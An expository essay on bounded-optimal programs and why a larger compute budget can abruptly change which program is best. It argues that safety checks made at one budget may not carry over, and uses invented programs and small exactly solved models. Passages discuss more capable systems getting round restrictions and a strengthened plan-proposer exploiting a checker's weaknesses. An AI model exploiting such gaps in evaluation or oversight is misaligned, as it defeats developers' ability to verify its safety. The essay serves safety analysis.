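# Bounded-optimal programs on larger machines: when more compute changes the best behaviour

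## What a bounded-optimal program is, and what a larger budget can mean

A bounded-optimal program is the program with the highest expected utility on a given task, out of all the programs a given machine can run. The comparison accounts for each program's delays and the machine's limited memory. Several artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s because they wanted a standard of rational behaviour that a physical computer could meet. The best program depends on the machine, so with more speed or memory a different program may become the best one, and it may act differently. This matters for AI safety because developers check a system at one level of computing power and may later run it, or a successor, at a higher one.

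### Chess under a clock

Chess is a finite game with no chance or hidden information, so every position has at least one move that is best against perfect play. A computer could in principle find it by following every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards, but there are far too many continuations. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120, and exhaustive solutions exist only for endgames with a few pieces.

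Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), imagine a chess program playing grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searched the whole tree would find the right move, but it would take perhaps 10^50 times too long, so it would run out of time and lose. The behaviour "always make the move that maximises expected points" is therefore mathematically well defined, but no program on an ordinary computer produces it.

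Some program must still do best on that computer under that time limit. Russell and Subramanian suppose a machine with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, enough to hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs. A much smaller number of these play legal chess, and the one or more with the highest expected score against the given opponents are bounded-optimal. Nobody knows what such a program looks like, but the machine can run it.

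### The definitions

Russell and Subramanian distinguish an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. They describe the behaviour as an agent function, f, which assigns an action to every possible history of percepts (everything the agent has perceived so far), regardless of how the agent computes that action.

L_M is the set of all programs that a machine M can run. Running program l on M produces one agent function, written Agent(l, M). If the program is still computing when the next moment arrives, it may produce no action for that moment, so a program that computes for a minute before acting produces an agent that does nothing for that minute. Feasible(M) is the set of agent functions that programs in L_M can produce. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because M must compute a feasible function's outputs on time, whereas computability sets no time limit.

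A utility function U scores whole histories of the environment. The value of a program is the score of the history that its behaviour brings about:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

Here E is the environment and "effects" stands for the sequence of states that results. Where the designer has a set **E** of possible environments with a probability for each, V(l, M, **E**) is the probability-weighted average. The bounded-optimal program is then

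l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

or, in words, the program with the largest value among those that M can run.

Older standards of rationality optimise over something other than programs. Perfect rationality maximises V over all agent functions, whether or not any machine can produce them. Calculative rationality requires the program to eventually return the action that would have been right when it started thinking. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a requirement on computability and not on complexity. The full-search chess program meets this requirement but loses every game. Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II", requires choosing the best sequence of computations for each decision, counting the time they take. But choosing that sequence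 also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by optimising once, over whole programs, because "it is over programs that designers have control".

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) still uses this distinction. The paper points out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across every computable environment, does not account for its own computation. It refers readers to bounded optimality and the theory of metareasoning for the question of which computations to perform.

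### Safety properties, and why value can miss them

A safety property is a condition on behaviour. In the notation above, it defines a set S of acceptable agent functions, and program l has the property on machine M if Agent(l, M) belongs to S. One example is "never takes action a". Another is "halts within one second of the stop signal", which depends on the machine's speed.

S does not appear in the definition of l_opt. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and as a statement of the problem the designer has to solve. If the designer leaves a condition out of U, the maximisation does not take it into account. Suppose a tournament scores only points, but its organisers also want no program to contact an outside chess server. A program that consults the server and wins has a higher V than one that draws without consulting it.

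Writing the condition into U as a penalty is often the right remedy, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a finite penalty. A more awkward problem is that V depends on behaviour only through the histories that arise in **E**, whereas a safety property can cover every percept history. So two programs can have the same value and still act differently in a situation that the designer's set of environments leaves out.

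Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove how wide that gap can be. They classify policies (the term for agent functions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards) by the computing time they use. If one time limit exceeds another by rather more than a logarithmic factor, there are problems on which the best policy within the smaller limit earns exactly as much as the optimal policy on every training task, but arbitrarily less on infinitely many longer tasks. An evaluator who looked only at rewards on the training tasks could not tell the two policies apart. The theorem concerns reward, not safety, and the proof uses problems constructed to produce this gap, so it establishes that the gap can occur but not how often it does.

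### Three kinds of larger budget

A program's budget is the computing resources it may use: speed, time, memory or, for a language model, tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). Giving a program a faster machine is different from giving it more time. When Russell and Subramanian compare a program across machines, they speed the machine up by a factor k instead of letting the program run k times as long. They do this because the programs they care about control their own running time, trading it against the quality of the answer, and the environment keeps changing while they run. Getting the same effect without a faster machine would require slowing down the whole environment.

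"More compute" can also mean three changes that people easily confuse, and a safety check done on M has different implications for each. We write M' for the larger machine.

Someone may run the program unchanged on M'. This is a frozen program, and the question is whether Agent(l, M') still belongs to S. An unchanged program may not stay safe, because its behaviour includes its timing. Some early PC games ran at a pace set by the processor's speed, so faster processors left players too little time to react. Manufacturers fitted a "turbo" button that could slow the machine down again.

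Scheduling theory has exact results on this. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied identical processors working through a set of tasks, some of which have to wait for others. Whenever a processor becomes free, it takes the first available task from a fixed priority list. Extra processors often shorten the job, but they also change the order in which tasks start, so a long task that used to start early can start last. Going from n processors to n' with the same list can multiply the total time by up to 1 + (n − 1)/n', and Graham gives examples that come arbitrarily close to this bound. For a move from 10 processors to 11, the bound is about 1.8.

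The effect can make a safety check unreliable. Engineers of real-time systems, such as those in vehicles, need to know the longest time a set of tasks can take, and they often estimate it by simulating a run in which every task takes its worst-case time. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven tasks on a mix of processors, where this simulation yields 18 time units but the run takes 20.5 when some tasks finish early. A more cautious simulation, which treats every processor as the slowest of its kind, yields 20, which is still too low. Anyone who had certified the system for a deadline of 19 or 20 would have been wrong, even though the scheduling program was the same and no task had slowed down.

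One would instead want a test that *On the periodic behavior of real-time schedulers on identical multiprocessor platforms* (2013) calls "sustainable", meaning that improving a task's parameters, for instance by shortening its running time, cannot invalidate a pass. A sustainable test may exist even if the scheduling method itself lacks the corresponding property. Zhu and colleagues change the scheduler rather than the test. They restrict in advance which processor takes which task and in what order, and prove that early finishes can then no longer lengthen the run. The restriction raised average response time by a modest 4.2% over all the systems they tried, but improved the worst case.

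We can instead choose or train a new program for M', which we call a re-optimised program. The argmax now runs over L_M', and the program it selects may share nothing with the old one. If the larger machine can imitate the smaller one exactly, the old program remains available, so the highest attainable value cannot fall. The same is true of Graham's processors if the tasks and their ordering constraints stay the same, because for any list on the smaller machine there is a list on the larger one that finishes at least as soon. The highest attainable value can also rise by any margin. Ghugare and colleagues prove that for some problems the optimal policy fits within a larger time limit, while every policy within a smaller one does arbitrarily worse.

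None of this implies that the new optimum will satisfy S. In one case from game theory, a limit on memory supports the behaviour most people would prefer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only equilibrium for players with unlimited computing power is to betray. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. They read this as a bounded-optimality result in which memory is bounded. They also speculate that good designs would mostly stay stable over a fair range of machine sizes, but where the best program does change, it can change abruptly.

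Finally, developers can give a trained model extra inference compute, which leaves its parameters unchanged but lets it compute for longer on each task, typically by having a language model write out more reasoning before it answers. Ghugare and colleagues treat computing time and parameter count as separate axes for this reason. They give the example of language models that cannot solve school mathematics problems in a single pass but solve them when they can write out the intermediate steps. A fixed-depth chess program on a faster machine takes the same steps sooner, whereas a model with a larger token allowance takes new steps, even though its parameters are fixed, and each new piece of text feeds into the next. Training selected those parameters under whatever allowance the model had then, so with a larger one it may be far from the best program available.

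The same check can therefore survive one of these changes and fail under another. In Graham's examples, keeping the old list on a larger machine violates the condition "finishes within the time measured on n processors", and choosing a new list satisfies it again. The chess server can give the opposite result. Suppose that in 8 megabytes, code for contacting a server would leave too little room for code that plays well, so the best program omits it. That program will not contact the server even on a machine a thousand times faster, but the best program for a machine with room for both might well do so. And if a program contains a routine that it reaches only after long deliberation, tests with a short time limit will never trigger it.

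### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) turned this worry into a requirement that AI designs keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the system's capability changes. Capability depends on more than budget, since better training methods also raise it, but adding compute is a common way to increase it.

Robustness to scaling up means that the design does not rely on the system being too weak to do harm. Garrabrant's test is to imagine that the system maximised whatever it is optimising for. A designer may expect the system to do a task in one way, but a more capable version may find another way that is disastrous. Or the designer may add restrictions so that the best way of reaching the goal has a welcome side effect, but a more capable version may get round the restrictions.

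Robustness to scaling down, conversely, requires that the design not rely on the system being strong enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts accordingly. If its predictions are perfect, it does only what people would accept, but if they are mediocre, the errors may multiply and it can end up pursuing something close to a random goal. The full-search chess program clearly lacks this robustness, since it is unbeatable on an infinitely fast machine but worthless on a real one. *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* (2022) extends the idea from systems to arguments. If someone claims that one method would be enough for safety provided it worked perfectly, the question is how much of the claim still holds when the method works well but not perfectly.

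A system is robust to relative scale if it still works when some of its parts become more capable than others. If one part proposes plans and another checks them for flaws, strengthening only the proposer may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A larger budget can easily create this kind of imbalance when it goes to only one part.

Readers did not find all three equally convincing. One commenter on *Robustness to scale* saw little reason to worry about scaling down where tests can show that a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail, and thought there is often good evidence about relative strength too. Another replied that in an asymmetric game, training may improve one side's play faster than the other's. Adam Shimi, commenting on Garrabrant's post, doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two, since parts trained by the same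 approach need not differ much in power. These are fair points about scaling down and relative scale, but they depend on measuring the components at the budgets they will actually have. They apply much less to scaling up, because the stronger system may not exist yet. A reader with complex systems in mind also questioned designs that do look robust, arguing that scale-invariant properties usually hold over only some orders of magnitude.

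Garrabrant allows exceptions to this demand. He worries about designs that are not robust to scale because he expects capabilities to grow a great deal, but he also thinks such robustness is very hard to achieve. He concedes that people might knowingly build systems that lack it, as long as they are "careful not to push them too far". To follow that advice, they would need to know how large a budget is too large, which they cannot learn from a check at a single budget.

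## Why the best program can change abruptly while its score does not

A slightly larger budget often makes a substantially different program the best one, so a check at one budget is harder to carry over to another. If the larger machine can imitate the smaller one, the best value cannot fall, but there is no similar guarantee that the program achieving it will behave like the old one. A newly feasible program becomes the best one if its value is even slightly higher than the old program's, however differently it behaves.

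The argument assumes a fixed environment. If other players also get larger machines, the best value can fall, as it can for the players in Neyman's theorem once their memories are no longer limited. In a fixed environment, what happens when the best program changes depends on how the environment penalises slowness.

### A hard deadline

Russell and Subramanian work out the simplest cases for agents built from decision procedures, which they call rules. A rule takes t seconds to run and recommends an action whose expected reward, q, is the rule's quality. A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order, and the agent takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. With a fixed, known deadline, an action earns the same reward at any time up to the deadline and nothing after it. Their Theorem 1 states that the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish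 in time is then a bounded-optimal program.

They illustrate other results with three rules: r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7. Suppose the deadline is 2 seconds and the machine runs at s times its original speed, so that a rule that originally took t seconds now takes t/s. At speed 1, only r1 finishes, and the best value is 0.2. At speed 2.5, r2 also finishes and replaces r1, and the value jumps to 0.5. At speed 3.5, r3 replaces r2, and the value jumps to 0.7.

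Anyone recording scores would notice these jumps only after the program had changed. The score stays at exactly 0.2 between speeds 1 and 2.5, so a developer could double the machine's speed from 1 to 2, find the same program with the same score, and then get a different program by increasing the speed another 25%.

The jumps in value arise because the exact deadline is known. Russell and Subramanian also consider a deadline that is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. For speeds s of 1 and above, their formula then gives r2 alone a value of 0.5 − 0.25/s and r3 alone a value of 0.7 − 0.49/s. Both values are about 0.29 at speed 1.2, where they are equal, so the best program changes there without a jump in the score.

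This version of the problem also contains a tie that has nothing to do with speed. Running r1 before r2 has the same value as running r2 alone, because the benefit of having an early answer exactly offsets the delay to the better one. The behaviour differs all the same. If the deadline arrives after 3 seconds at speed 1, the longer program acts on r1's recommendation and the shorter one does nothing. (A designer who does not know how delay will matter can run rules of increasing length in turn, which is the idea behind Russell and Subramanian's universal program.)

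### Time at a price

In many tasks delay has a steady cost, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. If each second costs c, a rule on a machine of speed s is worth

q − ct/s

By Theorem 2, a single rule is again bounded-optimal, this time the one with the highest quality after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes.

In an invented example with a time cost of c = 0.1 per second, program A has quality 0.6 and takes 1 second on the original machine, while program B has quality 0.9 and takes 10 seconds. At speed 1, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth −0.1, so A is the better choice. Extra speed helps B more because B has more computing to do. At speed 3 both are worth 0.567, and at speed 10, A is worth 0.59 and B is worth 0.80.

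The crossover budget is therefore speed 3. In general, when B is both slower and better than A, it lies at

s* = c(t_B − t_A)/(q_B − q_A)

or the price of B's extra time divided by its extra quality. The best value passes through this point without a jump. Only its slope changes: just below speed 3 the value rises by about 0.011 per unit of speed, and just above it by about 0.11.

Russell and Subramanian's three rules follow a different sequence when each unit of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount c, instead of there being a deadline. The quality of each rule happens to be a tenth of its running time, so with c = 0.1 all three are worth exactly zero at speed 1. Below that speed it is better to do nothing, and above it r3 is the best of the three. Neither r1 nor r2 is the single best choice at any speed, although each was over some range of speeds under the deadline. Predicting the next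 program therefore requires knowing how delay affects utility as well as which programs are available.

Each program's value is a straight line when plotted against 1/s, and two different straight lines cross at most once. Any program that is ever best is therefore best over one unbroken range of speeds, so a tester who finds the same program best at speeds 2 and 8 can conclude that it is also best at speed 5. A finite list of programs also has a last crossover, beyond which the highest-quality program is always best. Both conclusions depend on a fixed list, and more memory can add programs to the list.

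### Other prices and other budgets

Value in this model depends on c and s only through the ratio c/s, so a more urgent task has the same effect as a slower machine. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, first presented in 1987) describes such a switch in intensive care. A computer has to estimate the probability that a patient has a certain condition before deciding on a costly treatment. One strategy uses random simulation, which eventually gives a precise answer. Another analyses a simplified model of the illness, which gives a rough answer sooner but improves less later on. Simulation is better until the patient begins to show critical signs of poor oxygenation. Delay then becomes much more harmful, and the simplified model is better. Under severe time pressure, a stored default rule may be worth more than any computed answer. A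 faster machine would produce the same switch in reverse. Horvitz sketched his curves to illustrate the reasoning and did not measure them. Some exactly solved models of decision-making also contain such jumps.

The penalty for thinking need not be proportional to time. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) calls a strategy resource-rational if, among all the strategies a person can carry out, it maximises expected utility minus the expected penalty for the time and mental resources it uses. With this more general penalty, the formula for s* changes, and the net values of two strategies might cross more than once. But if each strategy's net value varies continuously with the budget, one strategy can still overtake another only by passing through a budget at which their net values are equal.

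Users of language models face the same choice when they decide how much inference compute to buy. One common method samples several answers to a question and takes a majority vote. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) let the number of answers be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and chose for each question the number that maximised accuracy minus a penalty λ times the compute used. As λ falls, the best number for a given question can only increase, and it does so in jumps. If the only options were one answer and four, and four raised accuracy by 0.3, the best number would switch from one to four when λ fell below 0.1 per answer.

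Different questions switch at different prices. When Zhai and colleagues averaged the cost over whole sets of mathematics questions, it fell in steps as the price rose. An average over many tasks can therefore change in fairly small steps while the treatment of each task changes in large ones, and a developer who watches only the average may think that each task is changing gradually.

A crossover also requires the relative merit of two methods to depend on the budget, and some differences between methods do not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which requires a larger budget. The choice between Adam and SGD, two common training algorithms,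 seemed to make the same difference at every scale. The transformer's lead over the LSTM widened rather than reversed, so this is not an observed crossover, but it means that results at a small budget can be badly misleading about a large one.

### Harm that the score leaves out

Suppose now that program B causes some harm in 3% of its runs, that program A never causes it, and that the utility function does not count this harm. The safety property is that the system does not cause the harm. A developer who finds the best program at speed 1, 2 or 2.9 gets A, which passes every test, but at any speed above 3 the developer gets B.

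Running A for longer, or in more varied conditions, would not have helped, because the harm is not a rare fault of A. If each harm is as bad for people as losing 10 units of utility, the true value of the system falls from about 0.57 to about 0.27 at the crossover, while the recorded value stays the same.

If the designer subtracts a penalty p for each harm, B's quality falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.03p, and the crossover moves to 30/(10 − p). The table gives the values of both programs for three penalty sizes.

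| Speed | A | B, no penalty | B, penalty 5 | B, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.417 | 0.267 |
| 6 | 0.583 | 0.733 | 0.583 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A penalty of 5 moves the crossover from speed 3 to speed 6, and a penalty of 9 moves it to speed 30. A penalty of 10 or more removes it, because B's net quality is then no higher than A's and B is still slower.

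This makes penalties hard to judge by testing. On a machine of speed 5, penalties of 5 and 10 lead to the same program and no recorded harm, but only the larger penalty would still work on a machine twice as fast. Undetected harm also weakens a penalty. If inspectors detect only half of the cases, a nominal penalty of 10 has the effect of 5, and B becomes the best program again at speed 6.

The penalty needed to rule out B is B's advantage in quality divided by its rate of harm, here 0.3/0.03 = 10. If B caused harm in only 0.3% of runs, the penalty would have to be 100. A penalty that rules out B may not rule out a program with a greater advantage, which a larger machine might be able to run.

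### When the best choice moves smoothly

Not every optimum jumps as the budget changes. The standard result is Claude Berge's maximum theorem. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld, 2013) states it for minimising a cost, and reversing the sign gives the version for maximising value. The theorem requires value to depend continuously on the budget and the choice together. It also requires the set of available choices to be compact (in ordinary cases, closed and bounded, so that a best choice exists) and to change continuously with the budget.

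If both hold, the best value is a continuous function of the budget. The set of best choices is only upper semi-continuous, which means that after a small enough change in the budget, every best choice lies close to one that was best before. A choice that was among the best may still drop out after an arbitrarily small change. The switch at speed 3 is consistent with the theorem, because A is the only best program just below that speed, A and B are both best at it, and B is the only best program just above it. If there is exactly one best choice at every budget, that choice must change continuously with the budget.

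The theorem also explains why a deadline and a time penalty have different effects. Under the deadline, r2 becomes available only once the speed reaches 2.5. The set of available programs changes discontinuously there, so the value can jump. Under a time penalty, every program is available at every speed, and only its penalty changes.

With a finite list of programs, moving continuously simply means staying the same, because there is nothing between A and B to move through. Gradual change needs a continuous range of choices, such as how long to think. For another invented example, let a program that does t seconds of computing, as measured on the original machine, have quality 1 − e^(−t). Russell and Subramanian use a curve of this shape for the accuracy of neural networks that read postcodes in a mail sorter. With time at a price, the value is

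1 − e^(−t) − ct/s

and it is highest where another moment of computing gains exactly what it costs, at t = ln(s/c). With c = 0.1 the best amount is about 2.3 at speed 1 and 4.6 at speed 10. The faster machine does twice as much computing for each decision, though it finishes in a fifth of the time, and between these speeds the amount rises without a break.

Smooth change can still violate a safety property. If the property is that the program never does more than 4 units of computing before acting, the best program satisfies it up to a speed of about 5.5 and violates it at higher speeds. A developer who measured 2.3 and 3.0 units at speeds 1 and 2, and knew the shape of the curve, could predict when the program would reach the limit. Measurements of A at the same speeds would not help the developer predict B.

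A continuous range of choices is not enough to prevent jumps. The example works because each extra second of thinking adds less than the one before, which gives the net value a single peak. If quality instead reached 0.6 after 1 second, hardly improved for the next 8, and then climbed to 0.9 in the tenth, the net value would have two peaks, and the best thinking time would jump from one to the other, as the best program jumps from A to B. Even with a single peak, the conclusion applies only to thinking time, because two networks that take nearly the same time and have nearly the same accuracy may misread different letters.

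Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves similar results for reinforcement learning when the reward changes instead of the compute budget. If no reward changes by more than ε, the optimal values change by at most ε/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The best action changes continuously wherever it stays unique. Where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy from one to the other. In the model that penalises delay, the penalty is part of the reward, so a faster machine changes the reward. Xu applies the result to language models, which choose each token from a finite vocabulary, and interprets several known failures as switches between options that the reward did not separate. The theorems show that such switches are possible, but evidence about a particular model's rewards is needed to tell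 whether one of them caused its failure.

Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its choices, makes the policy change continuously again. If the system chose between the two invented programs this way, its probability of running B would rise steadily with B's advantage. With a moderate amount of randomness (a temperature of 0.05), it would run B about 5% of the time at speed 2, half of the time at speed 3 and 82% of the time at speed 4. The rate of harm would rise from 0.14% to 1.5% and then 2.5%. Testers might notice the problem before the crossover, but the system would harm some people at speeds where a strict maximiser would have harmed no one.

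### Detecting a change of program

Horvitz wanted reasoning systems to have "value continuity", meaning that a small change in resources should cause only a small change in the value of the computation. Because computers work in discrete steps, he accepted a bound on the size of any jump instead. This requirement is sensible for a system that must handle interruptions. The move from A to B fully meets it, even though the rate of harm rises from zero to 3%.

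Suppose developers choose the best program at each speed and record only its score. At speed 2.9 they record 0.566 for A, and at speed 3.1 they record 0.577 for B. An alarm for falling scores would not go off, because the score has risen. A would have scored only 0.568 at the higher speed, so the slightly larger rise could in principle reveal the change. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that, for any set of choices, wherever the best value has a well-defined slope, it equals the slope for the choice currently in use. In this model the slope is ct/s², so a developer who knew it exactly could work out the current program's running time.

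In practice, noise can easily hide the difference. If B succeeds in 90% of runs and fails in the rest, the developers would need nearly 4,000 runs at speed 3.1 before the gap of 0.01 was twice the standard error. A direct test for harm needs far fewer runs, because 100 runs of B have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. But this test requires running B, which the testers never do if they stop at speed 2.9.

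Recording the parts of the score separately makes the change of program easy to see. At speed 3, the change raises the success rate from 60% to 90% and the thinking time from a third of a second to more than 3 seconds, but these effects cancel in the total score.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found a similar pattern with training data as the budget. They analyse an idealised learner that balances a policy's complexity against its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. With few examples, the learner concentrates on a simple policy with high regret. Beyond a critical number of examples, n*, it moves to a more complex policy with lower regret. The ratio n*/log n* equals the extra complexity divided by the regret saved, which resembles the formula for s* with complexity in place of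 time. At n*, the two policies score equally on regret and complexity combined, but regret alone drops suddenly when the learner switches.

Elliott and colleagues then trained a neural network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. In one run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change of strategy, an estimate of complexity rose and regret fell sharply, so the changes were visible in a plain measure of performance. The theory predicted this pattern, although they have not yet worked out how their idealised learner relates to ordinary training.

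In every run of the same experiment, once the mouse was going straight to the cheese, the complexity estimate drifted down while regret and behaviour hardly changed. The network was representing much the same policy in a different way. This alone violates no condition on behaviour, but it means that steady scores and behaviour are weak evidence that the program inside has stayed the same.

Developers can also look for the next program before it becomes the best. At speed 2.9, B scores 0.555, only 0.01 less than A, so developers who examined every program scoring within 0.02 of the best would find B and could test it for harm. At speed 2 the gap is 0.15 and the same search would miss B, so developers have to repeat the search as the compute budget grows. For real systems, nobody has a complete list of candidates to search. Keeping A instead of switching to B lowers the score by 0.01 just past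 the crossover, at speed 3.1, but by 0.21 at speed 10, so a developer who puts off testing B gives up more with each increase in speed.

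## Small models in which the best strategy has been worked out exactly

Programs A and B in the last section's example behave differently because they were designed to. A sharp change of strategy is stronger evidence when it appears in a problem where nobody chose the alternatives in advance. Researchers in biophysics, game theory and computer science have solved several small problems of this kind, in which the scarce resource is energy, memory or search depth.

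### An organism that pays to remember

A cell that senses a chemical gets only noisy readings of its concentration. It can react to the latest reading alone, or it can also use energy to keep a record of earlier readings. Tottori and Kobayashi (2024), in *Resource Limitations induce Phase Transitions in Biological Information Processing*, found numerically that the best strategy switches abruptly as the available resources change. Tottori and Kobayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies*, derived the main features of the switch mathematically.

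In their model the environment has a state x that fluctuates at random but tends to return to zero:

dx = −x dt + √D dω

Here dω stands for continuous random shocks, and D sets their strength. The organism never sees x. It receives an observation y, which follows a normal distribution with mean x and variance E, so a larger E means less reliable senses. Its memory is a single number, z:

dz = v dt + √F dξ

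The organism controls v, the rate at which it rewrites the memory, and v may depend on both y and z. The memory also has random noise of its own, with strength F. From y and z the organism forms an estimate x̂ of the state. The best strategy is the pair of rules, one for v and one for x̂, that minimises the long-run average of

Q(x − x̂)² + Mv²

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises the effort of rewriting the memory. Tottori and Kobayashi interpret Q as the availability of energy, because an organism with a larger Q can use more energy to improve accuracy. They chose linear dynamics, normal noise and quadratic penalties, the best-behaved case in control theory, so that a kink in the problem itself could not cause a jump in the best strategy.

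In one of their examples, with F and M equal to 1, the best strategy at Q = 100 stores nothing in memory and estimates the state from the latest observation alone. At Q = 1000, the best strategy uses memory. As Q rises from 100 to 1000, a strategy that uses memory first appears as a local optimum that is worse than the memoryless strategy, and later becomes better.

The best rule for the memory has the form v = −gy − hz, where g controls how strongly the organism records what it observes, and h pulls the memory back towards zero so that the memory's own noise does not build up. The best values of g and h jump because the organism chooses them together. If h is fixed in advance, the best g stays at zero up to a threshold value of Q and then grows smoothly.

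Tottori and Kobayashi's formula for the cost shows why. When g and h are small, the improvement in accuracy is proportional to g²h, so neither is any use without the other. But damping the memory adds a cost proportional to h, and recording adds one proportional to g². A small enough step away from zero therefore always raises the total cost, however large Q is, and memory lowers it only when both g and h are substantial.

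With D, E, F and M all equal to 1, the formula gives a crossover at about Q = 44.5. There g jumps from 0 to about 0.95 (its sign does not matter) and h from 0 to about 0.9. The average squared error drops from 0.333 to 0.298, but the cost of running the memory exactly cancels this gain. If the safety property were that the system keeps no record of what it observes, the best strategy would satisfy it up to the crossover and violate it immediately afterwards.

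The energy weight Q matters only through the ratio Q/MF. An organism can make its memory more accurate by recording observations at a larger amplitude relative to the internal noise. But larger swings in z require a larger v, so the control cost of any given accuracy is proportional to MF. Doubling Q therefore has the same effect on the strategy as halving the cost of control or the noise in the memory. The problem then depends on only two numbers, E/D and QD/MF. Clock speed plays no part in the model, because the organism computes its estimate instantly at every moment, so the model extends the crossover argument to a different resource but does not test it on faster machines.

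Memory is most useful when sensory noise, E, is moderate. When E is small, the latest reading is good enough and memory adds little, but when E is very large, each reading contains too little information to be worth recording. By the formula, with D, F and M equal to 1, the best strategy starts to use memory above about Q = 260 for E = 0.1, 45 for E = 1 and 120 for E = 10. At Q = 100, it therefore uses memory only at the middle noise level. Anyone who tested only the two extremes would find no memory use and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between. Tottori and Kobayashi point to experiments in which people behaved similarly, relying on memory when their senses were moderately uncertain but not when the uncertainty was very low or very high.

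Tottori and Kobayashi also studied a cell chasing a moving target, where the distance to the target can grow without limit. The best strategy still jumps from memoryless to memory-based as sensory noise increases, but it does not jump back, because even a faint clue helps stop the cell from losing the target altogether. The dependence on Q/MF also no longer holds. They conclude that the discontinuity is fundamental, while the reversal and the dependence on Q/MF vary with the model, but two models are a narrow basis for calling the discontinuity fundamental.

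They also draw a conclusion about evolution that applies to any process of gradual improvement. Past the crossover, the memoryless strategy is still a local optimum, so a population that uses it gains nothing from small mutations. It needs a large mutation, or several that accumulate, to reach the better strategy. The observed strategy may therefore lag behind the optimum. A training method that makes small changes could likewise keep producing the memoryless strategy at budgets where it is no longer best, and a test at such a budget would be a misleading guide to what a more thorough search would find.

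Jumps also occur in the information bottleneck, a theory of compression in which a system summarises its observations in few bits while keeping as much information as possible about some quantity of interest. This framework limits the information in the summary, whereas the organism's problem penalises changes to the memory. Tottori and Kobayashi cite earlier work that reports discontinuous changes of strategy here, again with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, and suggest that such jumps could be characteristic of information processing under limited resources. The agreement between two such different frameworks is some evidence for this, but both results concern very simple systems.

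### Counting to the last round

The organism's environment does not react to it, but in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the environment is another player, who can react. Suppose each player earns 3 in a round where both cooperate and 1 in a round where both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. Both players know that they will play 10 rounds.

With unlimited computing power, each player reasons backwards. Nobody can punish a betrayal in round 10, so both will betray then. Cooperation in round 9 therefore earns no reward later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 10 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 30.

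Game theorists limit the players by having them use finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, which is its budget. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the present state and the other player's move. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) shows that two states are enough for tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each.

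A player that could count to the last round would do better against tit-for-tat by cooperating nine times and betraying in round 10, for a total of 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. But this strategy needs 10 states, because tit-for-tat makes the same move every time until then, so the automaton can tell the rounds apart only by its own state.

With these payoffs, an automaton with only five states can also gain by betraying in the last round. It cooperates four times, betrays once and starts again, so it betrays in rounds 5 and 10. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round 6, so the first betrayal loses a point overall, but the second gains 2, for a total of 31.

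| Most states allowed | Best score against tit-for-tat | One way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 30 | Cooperate throughout |
| 5 to 9 | 31 | Betray in rounds 5 and 10 |
| 10 or more | 32 | Betray in round 10 only |

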